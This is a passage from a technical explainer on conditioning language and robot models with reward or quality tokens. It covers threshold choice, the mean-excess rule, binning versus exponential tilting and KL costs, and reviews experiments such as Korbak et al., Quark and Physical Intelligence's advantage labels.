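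A rough derivation shows where the exponential comes from. Let $I(a)$ be the KL divergence from $p_0$ of the tilt with mean $a$. For large $n$, the chance that $n$ segments average $a$ is roughly $e^{-n I(a)}$. If the first segment scores $r$, the others have to average $a + (a - r)/(n-1)$, and the chance of that is roughly

$$e^{-(n-1)\,I(a)\; -\; (a-r)\,I'(a)} .$$

The derivative $I'(a)$ is the strength $\lambda$ of the tilt with mean $a$, so the only factor that depends on the first segment is $e^{\lambda r}$. Each extra point scored in one segment multiplies the probability that the others make up the rest of the total by about the same factor.

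When segments have scores from 1 to 6, all equally likely, we can calculate the exact probabilities by counting combinations of scores. The table shows the probability of each score for one segment in documents that average exactly 4.5.

| Segments per document | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 11% |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.188 | 0.263 | 0.313 | 6.2% |
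| 10 | 0.047 | 0.077 | 0.119 | 0.176 | 0.247 | 0.334 | 1.4% |
| Exponential tilt | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 | – |

With two segments the result is a truncation, and with ten it is close to the tilt. A threshold label also approaches the tilt as documents get longer. If the label marks every document that averages at least 4.5, nearly all long documents with the label only just reach 4.5. So a noise-free bin on document averages can tilt the distribution of sentences, while the same kind of bin on single sentences, which Korbak, Shi and colleagues used, truncates it.

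The whole document, however, follows a slice or truncation of the base distribution over documents, not a tilt. The KL divergence of this distribution from the base is the negative log of the fraction of documents with that label. For ten segments averaging exactly 4.5, that is 4.29 nats, compared with 1.78 nats for ten independently tilted segments. The label also becomes exponentially rarer as documents get longer. With 100 segments, fewer than one document in 50 million would average 4.5 or more.

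Real documents reach high averages far more often than that because their sentences aren't independent. A careful author writes many good sentences in a row, so a label for a high average mainly selects careful authors. Suppose half the authors in a corpus write only sentences that score 4 or 5, in equal numbers, and everyone else averages well below 4.5. A long document with an average of 4.5 then almost certainly comes from the first group. A model trained on the label would copy these authors and never write a sentence that scores 6. If all six scores were equally common in the corpus, the tilt would instead make 6 the most common score.

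## Choosing the threshold

Guidance and random labels each have a setting that, like β, controls how far the model moves from the base distribution. A plain "top" token has only its threshold t, so the choice of t determines that distance.

### The mean-excess rule

Suppose a developer has a value of β in mind and wants the best threshold for it. Truncation costs $\log(1/q)$ nats, so the penalised objective depends on the threshold as

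$$J(t) = m(t) - \beta \log\frac{1}{q(t)}, \qquad m(t) = \mathbb{E}_{p_0}[r \mid r \ge t] .$$

Now raise t slightly, so that a small fraction ε of the labelled text loses its label. If scores are continuous, that text scored almost exactly t, which is $m(t) - t$ below the average for labelled text. Losing it raises the average by about $\varepsilon\,(m(t) - t)$. The KL divergence grows by about ε nats, at a cost of βε. Raising the threshold therefore pays as long as $m(t) - t$ is larger than β, and at the best threshold

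$$\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[r - t \mid r \ge t] = \beta .$$

The left side is the mean excess, the average amount by which texts above the threshold exceed it. It is also the number of score points gained from the next nat of divergence.

A developer can also use the rule in reverse, to find β from a threshold. If the threshold is 3.2 and the labelled texts average 3.9, the threshold can be optimal only when β is 0.7. The developer can calculate this from the labelled data before training.

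For scores with a standard normal distribution, the rule gives these thresholds:

| β | Best threshold | Top share | Objective, best truncation | Objective, tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.94 | 97% | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −0.48 | 68% | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 13% | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 3.53 | 0.02% | 1.66 | 2.00 |

The unchanged base model scores 0 on this objective. When the penalty on divergence is large, even the best threshold scores barely above 0, because a mild truncation only removes the worst texts and leaves the rest in their original proportions. At β = 0.25, the best threshold scores 83 percent as high as the tilt, but the label then covers only about one text in 4,700.

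The best top share is very sensitive to β, but small errors in the share barely lower the objective. At β = 0.5, a top-fifth token scores 0.595 and a top-tenth token 0.604, compared with 0.607 for the best threshold. Larger errors lower the score more, to 0.45 for a top-half token and 0.36 for a top-hundredth token.

With whole-number scores, the threshold can only move in steps, so the developer has to compare the objective before and after each step. For the six equally likely replies at β ≈ 2.69, dropping the worst reply raises the objective from 3.50 to 3.51, and dropping the second worst too lowers it to 3.41. The best threshold therefore gains 0.01 points, compared with 0.52 for the tilt.

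### When the rule finds no maximum

Setting the mean excess equal to β finds a maximum only if the mean excess falls as t rises. The mean excess then goes from above β, where raising the threshold increases the objective, to below β, where it doesn't. The mean excess falls for any density whose logarithm is concave and not a straight line, including the normal, logistic and uniform densities.

If the scores also have a lowest value, the mean excess may start below β, in which case it is best to use no threshold. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, this happens once β reaches 0.5. At that β, the tilt still improves on the base model, from 0.50 to 0.58.

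Exponentially distributed scores are the borderline case. Their mean excess is the same at every threshold, so the objective keeps growing with t if the mean excess is larger than β, and any truncation lowers it if the mean excess is smaller. With heavier tails, the rule gives the worst threshold. Suppose the share of text above t is $1/t^3$, for t from 1 upwards, so that the mean excess is t/2. At β = 2 the rule gives t = 4, where the objective is −2.3, compared with 1.5 for the unchanged model. Truncation beats the unchanged model once t exceeds about 10.3, a score that one text in 1,100 reaches, and the objective then grows without limit as t rises.

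The tilt doesn't solve this, because its normalising constant Z is infinite for such scores at every β, and the penalised problem has no optimum. In practice an optimum exists because a finite corpus always has a highest score, but it may consist of a handful of the highest-scoring texts, where scoring errors matter most.

Even when scores are bounded, a developer who raises the threshold step by step and stops when the objective J falls can miss a better threshold. Suppose 95 percent of texts score evenly between 0 and 1, and the other 5 percent between 3 and 4. The mean excess at the bottom is 0.65, which is less than β = 0.9, so a low threshold reduces J and the search stops. A threshold of 3 would have raised J from 0.65 to 0.80. It is safer to calculate J at every candidate threshold, which requires only the list of scores.

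### One threshold for all prompts

Each prompt has its own distribution of replies and therefore its own top share. As with a pass/fail check, the same token shifts the distribution by 0.69 nats on an easy prompt, where half the replies pass, and by 4.6 nats on a hard one, where one in a hundred passes.

Suppose the scores of replies to each prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the average for the hard prompt is 2.33 lower. The table gives the resulting gain over the base model on the penalised objective at β = 0.5.

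| Threshold | Top share, easy / hard | Gain, easy | Gain, hard | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, at the easy prompt's average | 50% / 1% | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| One, at its best value | 67% / 3% | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| A separate one for each prompt | 13% / 13% | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Two separate thresholds, one for each prompt, work much better than any single threshold. A single threshold is too lenient on the easy prompt and too strict on the hard one, and moving it reduces one error but increases the other.

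The two separate thresholds give the same top share because difficulty shifts all the scores for a prompt without changing their spread. Spread does affect the best top share, which for normal scores with standard deviation σ depends only on β/σ. At β = 0.5, the best top share is 13 percent for a prompt with σ = 1 and 68 percent for one with σ = 0.5. Labelling a fixed percentage of replies to every prompt is optimal only if replies vary equally in quality for all prompts. Where replies hardly vary, labelling a fixed share q still produces a KL divergence of $\log(1/q)$ nats but improves quality very little.

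The advantage of a single threshold is that the label means the same thing for every prompt. Suppose a program checks answers to mathematics questions, and 1 percent of the answers to a hard question are right. A per-prompt label for the "best" 13 percent would then include twelve wrong answers for every right one. A single threshold is harder to meet on hard prompts, but that is unavoidable if the label is to mean that an answer is correct. Per-prompt thresholds make more sense for graded qualities such as clarity, where the best available answer is worth having even if it would be mediocre for another prompt.

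Per-prompt thresholds also need more data. The labeller has to know how replies to the same prompt usually score, but a web corpus typically has only one continuation for each context. The labeller can generate more replies, or train a second model to predict the expected score and then label each text by how far its score exceeds the prediction. Subtracting the prediction corrects for some prompts being harder than others, but not for scores varying more on some prompts than on others.

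### The mix of topics

If the model writes without a prompt, a single threshold also changes what it writes about. Let topic k make up a share $a_k$ of the corpus, and let a fraction $q_k$ of its texts pass. After the "top" token, its share is

$$a_k' = \frac{a_k\, q_k}{q}, \qquad q = \sum_k a_k\, q_k .$$

Suppose a corpus is one tenth encyclopedia articles, of which 60 percent pass the threshold, and nine tenths forum posts, of which 10 percent pass. Overall, 15 percent of the corpus passes. After the token, 40 percent of samples are encyclopedia articles, four times their share in the corpus.

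The KL divergence splits accordingly into a cost for changing topics and a cost for selecting within them:

$$\log\frac{1}{q} = \sum_k a_k' \log\frac{a_k'}{a_k} + \sum_k a_k' \log\frac{1}{q_k} .$$

In the example, the change in topic mix accounts for 0.31 of the 1.90 nats. Using a separate top-15-percent threshold for each topic also gives a total of 1.90 nats, but all of it comes from selection within topics, and the topic mix stays the same.

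A higher threshold can shift the mix of topics further. Suppose two topics are equally common and have normally distributed scores, with the second averaging one standard deviation below the first. The first topic supplies 87 percent of the labelled text if the threshold is one standard deviation above that topic's average, and 94 percent if it is two standard deviations above.

Like truncation, an exponential tilt of unprompted text favours topics that score well, because it multiplies each topic's share by the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ within the topic. RLHF normally avoids this because the developers choose the prompts and the penalised objective applies only to the replies.

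A change of source can by itself lower an undesirable score. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (MeCo, 2025) tested this with the toxicity measurements used by Korbak, Shi and colleagues. When its models received English Wikipedia's address as a label, their unprompted samples became less toxic, although no one had scored the training text for toxicity. The effect appeared even in a model with ordinary pretraining, but it was stronger in the model trained with source addresses. A "good" token may therefore improve unprompted samples partly by moving the model towards politer sources.

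### Thresholds in language-model pretraining

Korbak and colleagues used a different scorer for each of their three tasks and chose a separate threshold for each. For offensive language, the score was a classifier's estimate of the probability that a sentence is toxic. For personal information, it was the number of names, addresses and similar items per character, and for Python code, the number of style violations per character. Their rewards are the negatives of these scores. The paper lists its thresholds as positive numbers, so they presumably apply to the scores themselves, where lower is better.

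| Task | Limit for the "good" token | Limit for keeping a document when filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 0.00056 | 0.00078 |
| Personal information | 0 | 0.000286 |
| Python style | 0 | 0.00236 |

With a limit of zero, a "good" sentence contains no detected personal information and a "good" line of code has no violations, so these segments have the highest possible reward. The truncated distribution is then exactly the limit of the exponential tilt as β goes to zero, and truncation loses nothing by treating them all equally. The toxicity limit comes close to this, because two "good" sentences can differ by at most 0.00056 in toxicity. The mean excess is therefore at most 0.00056, and by the mean-excess rule the threshold suits only a β no larger than that. In all three tasks, the token corresponds to maximising reward with almost no penalty.

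The researchers chose t by varying it for both conditional training and filtering, and plotting the average score of samples against the KL divergence from GPT-3, a much larger model whose text they used as a proxy for general ability. These two measures resemble the two terms of the penalised objective, but the divergence uses a different reference and runs in the opposite direction. In this direction, a model that followed a noise-free "good" token perfectly would have infinite divergence if GPT-3 ever wrote a "bad" sentence. The measure is usable only because trained models still give "bad" sentences some probability after a "good" token, which somewhat lowers their divergence.

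Two implementation details also affect the target. The researchers left 1 percent of the sentences unlabelled, which slightly reduced the divergence from GPT-3. For toxicity and personal information, they placed the "good" token only at the start of a sample and blocked both tokens afterwards. Later sentences therefore have no label of their own and stay clean largely because clean sentences tend to follow one another. For code, the model could write a new "good" token before each line.

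Unprompted samples don't show how much of the improvement comes from a change of topic. An adversarial test is more informative here because the attacker, another language model, chose the prompts. It wrote them to provoke bad output and, over ten rounds, built on those that had worked best. The model with conditional training still had toxicity and personal information scores up to ten times lower than the ordinary model's, but its scores kept rising with each round, with no clear plateau.

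Labels worked less well when they were introduced later in training. On personal information, conditional training throughout pretraining lowered the average score to 0.0013, while ordinary training on the first half of the data followed by labelled text lowered it only to 0.0018.

Filtering was the strongest alternative to conditional training. It deletes documents whose average reward is below a threshold and repeats the remaining ones to keep the number of training tokens the same. It was best or second best at avoiding bad text on every task, and beat conditional training on Python style. But for personal information and code, it moved the model further from GPT-3 than any other method did. Filtering by a document's average also discards good sentences in the deleted documents and leaves some bad sentences in the rest.

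More recent work also supports applying the threshold to smaller units, which removes less unobjectionable text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered single tokens instead of documents to remove medical knowledge from language models. Token filtering reduced the unwanted ability as much as document filtering did, with less damage to other abilities.

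*Safety Pretraining* (2025) marks the bottom of the scale instead. It inserts copies of a warning token at random positions in segments that a scorer found unsafe, and never in other text. The number of copies is 5 percent of the segment's length. At sampling time, a search procedure steers away from continuations in which the warning token is likely. The ideal version is a truncation with a large q. If 10 percent of text were unsafe, for example, avoiding all of it would give a KL divergence of 0.11 nats from the original distribution, less than a sixth of the divergence for a top-half token.

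### The comparison with exponential weights

Korbak and colleagues also tried exponential loss weights, whose ideal target is the tilt. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) gives each segment the weight $e^{r/\beta}$, and advantage-weighted regression (AWR) first subtracts a predicted reward from $r$. Both lowered the scores for bad text only slightly and, over the three tasks combined, reduced general ability. The table shows the average result on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, after further training on each test.

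| Pretraining | Toxicity models | Personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| "Good" and "bad" tokens | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| AWR | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| RWR | 58.2 | 70.1 |

The settings made the tilts extremely weak, so these results don't show that truncation works better than tilting. For toxicity, RWR used β = 1 with rewards between −1 and 0, so the most toxic sentence possible still had 37 percent of the weight of a harmless one. Even a perfect tilt with those weights can reduce the average toxicity of sentences by at most a factor of 2.7, from the ordinary model's 0.0141 to about 0.005. The "good" token brought it to 0.0011. To match the token, the tilt would have needed a β below 0.4.

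For personal information, RWR used β = 10. A 100-character sentence with one email address has a weight of 0.999, so the target is almost the same as the base distribution. The experiment therefore compares a nearly complete truncation with a very mild tilt. Korbak and colleagues did tune β, though, and smaller values may have trained badly because they make the weights more uneven.

Such mild weights also cannot explain the loss of ability on the toxicity task, where RWR's score of 58.2 is not far above the 53.4 of a model with no pretraining. Batch size is a more likely cause. On that task, RWR and AWR used batches 16 times as large as the other methods did, so they made a sixteenth as many updates on the same amount of text. On the personal information task, all the methods used the same batch size, and the gap nearly disappeared.

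### Thresholds for robot actions

The clearest use of a threshold in place of β comes from robotics, in the report by Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence on $\pi^*_{0.6}$, a model that controls robot arms from camera images and written instructions. A second network predicts how many steps remain until the task succeeds. They estimate an action's advantage by comparing what followed it with this prediction. If the advantage is above a threshold, the action is labeled "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". The model trains on all the data and is given the positive label when it acts.

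The researchers set the threshold separately for each task, by choosing the share of data that should pass:

| Stage | Share labelled positive | Cost of a noise-free label (nats) | β for which it is best (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on demonstrations | about 30% | 1.20 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning on the robot's own attempts | about 40% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Fine-tuning on T-shirts and shorts | about 10% | 2.30 | 0.47 |

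The last two columns are calculated from the shares, the last one assuming normally distributed advantages. The costs are per labelled decision, and a folding task contains many such decisions. The pretraining shares come from the report's appendix. Its main text instead sets the threshold at the 30th percentile of the second network's predictions, which is a different quantity.

The threshold is stricter for T-shirts and shorts because training on good demonstrations had already produced a policy that nearly always succeeded but worked slowly. Raising the threshold selects for faster actions. After two rounds of collecting data and retraining, the robots completed about 50 percent more items per hour.

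Amin and colleagues relate their method to the regularised optimum, the exponential tilt that maximises reward minus a KL penalty. They then discuss a "closely related but less well-known result", Frans and colleagues' improvement guarantee. This guarantee covers a hard threshold, but it ensures only that the new policy is no worse than the original, which is much weaker than being the best policy for some penalty.

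Amin and colleagues got good results more easily by moving the threshold than by keeping it at zero and tuning the guidance weight. They describe the choice of threshold as a trade-off between regularisation and optimality. High guidance weights pushed the robot towards the extremes of its learned actions and made its movements too aggressive. Guidance also had no effect on the part of the model that predicts tokens one at a time. They mostly relied on the threshold and added moderate guidance weights of 1.5 to 2.5 where this helped. Unlike the guidance weight, the threshold can't be changed without retraining.

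On the T-shirt task, Amin and colleagues compared the positive label with AWR on the same data. AWR reached a reasonable success rate but produced a much slower policy. They think such methods are weaker because the weights discard much of the data or sharply reduce its influence. As in the language-model experiments, this is evidence about how well each method trains, since the ideal tilt can't score worse than a truncation on the penalised objective. In simulated control tasks, Zhou and Levine found that the hard zero threshold usually did worse than their continuous labels, which they attribute to the two-valued label discarding information about action quality.

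Advantages are relative to the current situation, so a threshold on them doesn't penalise actions for being taken in difficult situations, but the share of actions that pass can depend on how spread out the advantages are. Suppose the advantages are normal with mean 0, and the threshold is 0.25. Where their standard deviation is 1, 40 percent of actions pass. Where it is 0.1, because the choice of action hardly matters, only 0.6 percent pass. The mean-excess rule instead requires a larger share to pass where the choice matters less. A threshold of zero lets half the actions pass in both situations, and dividing the advantages by their standard deviation in each situation, as Zhou and Levine do, also equalises the shares. In the robot data, luck in the outcome of an attempt adds to the spread, so the real shares probably differ less. But where the choice of action hardly matters, the positive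 label then mostly marks good luck.

Human corrections also change the target. When an operator took over from the robot, Amin and colleagues labelled the operator's actions positive regardless of their advantage, assuming that experts correct well. If corrections were 10 percent of the data and 40 percent of the remaining actions passed the threshold, corrections would make up 22 percent of the positive examples. The label would then partly mean "act like the operator", just as a quality label on mixed text partly means "write like an encyclopedia". *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots, kept this rule when it adapted the method as a baseline. It labelled actions above the 70th percentile of advantage positive, so 30 percent of actions were positive before it added the corrections.

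## Choosing the number and width of bins

Many labelling schemes use more than two tokens. Cui and colleagues used five levels for documents, and Lee and colleagues used 121 for game returns. A finer scale preserves more information about the score but leaves fewer training examples for each token.

### What a bin discards

As with a single threshold, texts that share a token keep their base odds relative to each other. Suppose a bin covers scores from 4 to 5, and one text in it scores 4.9 and another 4.1. Binning doesn't change the odds of the first text relative to the second, while an exponential tilt with β = 0.5 would multiply them by $e^{1.6} \approx 5$.

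*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the effect of discarding these differences, though in rewards rather than tokens. Its models draw a box around an object in a photograph and are scored from 0 to 1 by how much the box overlaps the true one. One model earned a reward for any overlap above 0.5, another for any overlap above 0.75, and a third earned the overlap itself. All three succeeded about 78 percent of the time at the 0.5 standard. At the 0.75 standard, the first model succeeded only 30 percent of the time, compared with about 63 percent for the other two, because its reward did not increase when it improved a box that already passed 0.5. The model with the 0.75 cutoff did about as well at both standards as the one rewarded with the overlap itself.

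### Mixing bins to approximate a tilt

With exact score labels, a program can produce the exponential tilt by drawing the score token from a tilted distribution. The same recipe works approximately with bins. Let $s_k$ be the share of base text in bin $k$, $\mathbb{E}_k$ an average over the base text in that bin, and $m_k$ the bin's mean score. The program draws bin $k$ with the probability that the tilt gives it,

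$$a_k = \frac{s_k\, \mathbb{E}_k[e^{r/\beta}]}{Z} ,$$

and the model then writes a text after that bin's token. Each bin gets the right total probability, so the only errors are in the proportions within bins. The shortfall in the KL-regularised objective is β times the KL divergence from the tilt, which here reduces to

$$\beta \sum_k a_k \left( \log \mathbb{E}_k[e^{r/\beta}] - \frac{m_k}{\beta} \right) .$$

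Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result in probability theory, limits the bracket to $\Delta^2/(8\beta^2)$ if the bin has width Δ. To see why, treat the bracket as a function of $\lambda = 1/\beta$. At λ = 0, both its value and its slope are zero. Its second derivative is the variance of the scores in the bin after a tilt of strength λ. Scores confined to an interval of width Δ have a variance of at most $\Delta^2/4$, which they reach when half the probability sits at each end. Integrating twice gives $\lambda^2\Delta^2/8$, and multiplying by β gives

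$$\text{shortfall} \le \frac{\Delta^2}{8\beta} .$$

Whether a bin is narrow or wide therefore depends only on its width relative to β. If the width Δ equals β, the shortfall is at most β/8, the reward equivalent of an eighth of a nat. Halving the width divides this bound by four. For Lee and colleagues' tokens, which are one point wide with β = 12, the bound is about 0.01 points.

The six equally likely replies show how large an effect a few bins can have. If we sort them into three bins of two and keep β ≈ 2.69, the tilt gives probabilities of 0.13, 0.28 and 0.59 for requesting the bottom, middle and top tokens.

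| Score of reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential tilt | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 | 4.02 |
| Three tokens, drawn at random | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.294 | 0.294 | 3.97 |
| Top token every time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.54 |

The mixture falls short of the tilt by 0.046 points, almost exactly the bound, because each bin has half its text at each end. The last two rows use the same trained model and three tokens. Always requesting the top token loses 1.43 points compared with the mixture, so the choice of request matters far more here than the width of the bins.

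For smooth score distributions and narrow bins, the shortfall is about a third of the bound, because the scores within each bin are spread almost evenly and so have a variance of about $\Delta^2/12$. The next table uses standard normal scores, β = 0.5 and bin edges at multiples of the width. In this setting, the tilt gains 1.00 over the base model.

| Bin width (standard deviations) | Bound on the shortfall | Actual shortfall |
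|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

The best single threshold at this β falls short by 0.39. Even bins two standard deviations wide fall short by less if the program mixes their tokens.

### The open-ended top bin

The bound holds only if every bin has a finite width, but the top bin is often open, as in "4.5 and above". Under a strong tilt, most samples fall in that bin, where the token cannot give the best texts extra weight.

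With standard normal scores and β = 0.25, the tilt has a mean of 4, and 98 percent of its samples score above 2. If the top bin starts at 2, the texts that follow its token have an average score of only 2.37. Even if the lower bins are infinitely narrow, the best mix of tokens reaches an objective of 1.48, compared with 2.00 for the tilt.

One remedy is to split the top bin until the tilted distribution puts little probability on the part that stays open. At β = 0.25, that part would have to start at a score of about 6, which one text in a billion reaches. Bins can approximate a mild tilt with an ordinary corpus, but a strong tilt favors scores that few or none of the corpus's texts reach. If the score has a maximum, the top bin has a finite width, and the bound applies again with that width in place of Δ.

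### Equal widths and equal shares

Janner, Li and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, describe the two common ways to place bin edges. Equal-width bins cover equal ranges of the score and preserve distances on its scale, but a few outliers can stretch the range so much that many tokens have no training examples. Equal-share bins each hold the same fraction of the data, so every token occurs, but they preserve only the order of the scores.

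Equal-share labels keep the order of the scores but lose their scale, which matters for tilting. Cubing every score would leave the labels unchanged but would change the exponential tilt. A program that favours each bin over the one below by a constant factor therefore tilts by rank rather than by score. To approximate a tilt of the score, the developer has to record each bin's mean $m_k$ and draw bin $k$ with probability proportional to $s_k\,e^{m_k/\beta}$, where $s_k$ is the bin's share. These weights are optimal for any set of bins, because choosing among bins is the original penalised problem with $m_k$ as the score. Ignoring the scale can be an advantage if the scale is unreliable.

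Giving each bin an equal share of the text also makes bins narrow where text is common and wide where it is rare. If scores are normally distributed and split into five such bins, the three middle bins are 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations wide, while the top bin covers everything more than 0.84 standard deviations above the mean. At β = 0.5, the best mix of these five tokens reaches 0.71 on the objective, compared with 0.60 for the top token alone. Equal-width bins one standard deviation wide reach 0.93.

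Janner and colleagues compared the two schemes on nine simulated locomotion datasets. The average score was 72.6 with equal widths and 78.9 with equal shares. Nearly all of the difference came from one dataset, where a simulated runner scored 40.8 with equal widths and 95.0 with equal shares. Without that dataset, the averages are 76.6 and 76.9. Janner and colleagues attribute the runner's low score to the large range of velocities, which made equal-width bins too coarse to reproduce the expert's precise movements. Their model turned every number into tokens, including positions and actions, and it planned by searching over predicted rewards instead of following a quality label. The result illustrates how outliers affect equal-width bins, but it is weak evidence about which scheme suits a reward token.

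### Examples per token

Narrow bins preserve more of the differences between scores, but spread the data over more tokens. For normal scores and a million texts, the equal-width bin from 3 to 4 holds about 1,300 texts and the bin from 4 to 5 about 31. Under the tilt at β = 0.5, the bin from 4 to 5 is requested about once in 47 samples, but a model can't learn much about a distribution over texts from 31 examples.

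A rough calculation shows how the number of bins should grow with the amount of data. Suppose the error in fitting each reward token, in nats, is inversely proportional to the number of texts labeled with it, as in simple statistical models. With $K$ bins over a fixed range and $N$ texts, the loss from bin width is proportional to $1/K^2$ and the loss from poor fitting to $K/N$. Their sum is smallest when $K$ is proportional to the cube root of $N$, so eight times as much data would justify only twice as many bins.

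This treats each token as if a separate model learned it. In a real network the tokens share almost all their parameters, so extra tokens should do less harm. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter language models on educational web text and found that finer labels did not hurt performance. One model received a quality label with three levels before each document, and another received the unrounded quality score multiplied by ten and rounded down. The model with three-level labels averaged 46.6 on nine tests, about the same as the 46.7 from ordinary training. The model with finer labels averaged 47.3, and it needed 60 billion training tokens to match ordinary training at 100 billion.

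The models took these tests with an empty label, so the gain reflects how efficiently they learned, not the text they write on request. The order reversed when the label came after the document and the model had to predict it, with 47.1 for three levels and 46.8 for the finer score. These differences are too small to settle how many levels are best, but the experiment is evidence against the worry that many levels must waste data.

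Finer labels also have to be correct. In *ALIGN*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to label moments in robot recordings, and compared a version with two classes, "forward" and "not forward", to one with a third, neutral class. When they merged the three classes into two for comparison with human labels, the classifier's F1 score, which combines missed and false positives, was 87.3 percent on one task and 88.5 on the other. The two-class version scored 87.5 and 89.9. The neutral class therefore did not improve accuracy, at least when the user only wants to request good behaviour.

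### Five bins in Quark

The best-known method with several reward bins is Quark, from 2022. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, used it to make GPT-2, an early language model, write less toxic text. It repeats three steps:

1. The model writes a continuation for each of 85,000 prompts, and a commercial toxicity classifier scores it. All continuations go into a pool.
2. A program sorts the whole pool by score, cuts it into five equal parts, and gives each part a token. Old samples get new labels along with the new ones.
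3. The model trains by next-token prediction on samples from all five parts, each preceded by its token.

The samples come from the base model in the first round and from the current model with the best token in later rounds. Since the ranking covers all prompts together, prompts that provoke insults contribute fewer samples to the best part.

The training loss also has a KL term, but it runs in the opposite direction from the usual penalty: Lu and colleagues use $\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, \pi)$ for each next token. Together with the prediction loss, this has a simple optimum. For a text so far $h$ from bin $k$ and a possible next token $v$, the best prediction is

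$$\pi(v \mid h, k) = \frac{p(v \mid h, k) + b\, p_0(v \mid h)}{1 + b} ,$$

where $p(v \mid h, k)$ is the frequency of $v$ in the bin and $b$ is the weight of the KL term. The penalty therefore mixes in a little of the base model instead of tilting anything. At their setting of $b = 0.05$, the base model has a share of 4.8 percent in each prediction, so even a perfectly trained Quark model sometimes writes text from below its threshold. The measured effect was small. Removing the term changed the toxicity score from 0.194 to 0.192 and raised perplexity from 12.72 to 13.29. Perplexity here measures how surprising a larger GPT-2 model finds the samples, so lower values mean more fluent text.

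The main results come from 10,000 test prompts with 25 continuations each. The toxicity score is the highest among each prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. PPO was the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF at the time.

| Model | Toxicity of the worst of 25 | Prompts with a toxic sample | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.31 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.27 |
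| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.47 |

Quark has the better numbers in every column, but toxicity was measured with the same classifier that supplied the reward. When human raters compared samples from Quark and PPO on the same kind of prompt, they judged each model less toxic in 12 percent of comparisons. On creative-writing prompts, they preferred Quark by 15 percent to 8. Lu and colleagues report no error bars, so small differences may be due to chance.

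Raising the number of bins lowered toxicity and raised perplexity. Exact truncation leads one to expect this, since the best of $K$ equal bins is a top-$1/K$ token. For standard normal scores and a single round, the ideal values are:

| Equal-share bins | Mean after the top token | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.40 | 1.61 |
| 9 | 1.70 | 2.20 |

If the user always requests the best token, adding bins changes the ideal target only by raising the top threshold. A developer could get the same target with two labels split at that threshold. Dividing the lower bins more finely affects the target only if someone requests those bins.

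### What the lower bins contribute

Lu and colleagues also tried training on the best bin alone. The table shows results for this and other variants on validation prompts. Diversity is the number of distinct two-word sequences relative to the length of the text.

| Source of new samples | Bins in training | Toxicity | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best token | All | 0.194 | 12.72 | 0.79 |
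| Best token | Best only | 0.115 | 21.92 | 0.43 |
| Random token | All | 0.286 | 12.40 | 0.80 |
| Base model | All | 0.291 | 12.53 | 0.78 |
| No tokens at all | Best only | 0.263 | 14.19 | 0.73 |

Training on the top bin alone produced the least toxic text, but nearly halved diversity and made the samples much less fluent. The ideal target for a given pool depends only on the texts in the top bin, so it doesn't explain these results.

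Real models have limited data and shared parameters, so a network can learn from samples in the lower bins how to continue a prompt grammatically and on topic, and use this when it writes after the best token. Without those samples, it trains on only a fifth of the pool and repeats each text five times as often in the same number of steps. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model then overfits to the best bin. If it memorises a few safe phrases, it could make the problem worse by adding them to the pool, where they rank high and become training data again. Overfitting may also explain some of the drop in toxicity, since a model that repeats harmless phrases is rarely toxic.

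In the last row, where the model trains only on the best bin, toxicity was 0.115 with the reward token and 0.263 without it. I don't see a reason for this difference in the target distributions. The token is always the same and carries no information, so removing it should change very little. With no repeated runs, it's hard to tell how stable the result is.

Kang, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling*, apply Quark's loop to robot arms, with four bins for qualities such as speed and smoothness, each holding 25 percent of the data. They compared it with imitation of only the best 10 percent of successful attempts. The filtered policy succeeded at the task less often, while the policy with labels improved in both quality and success. They give the same explanation, that a robot can still learn how to complete the task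 from slow or clumsy successes. The comparison isn't quite clean, because the top bin is also a less demanding target than the best 10 percent. Performance got worse when they added failed attempts as further low-quality data.

### Repeated truncation and repeated tilting

After one round of perfect training, the top token gives the best fifth of base text. If a developer draws a fresh pool from that distribution and again labels the best fifth, the result is the best twenty-fifth of base text. Repeated truncation multiplies the shares, so after $n$ rounds the KL divergence from the base distribution is

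$$\log\frac{1}{q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{1}{q_i} .$$

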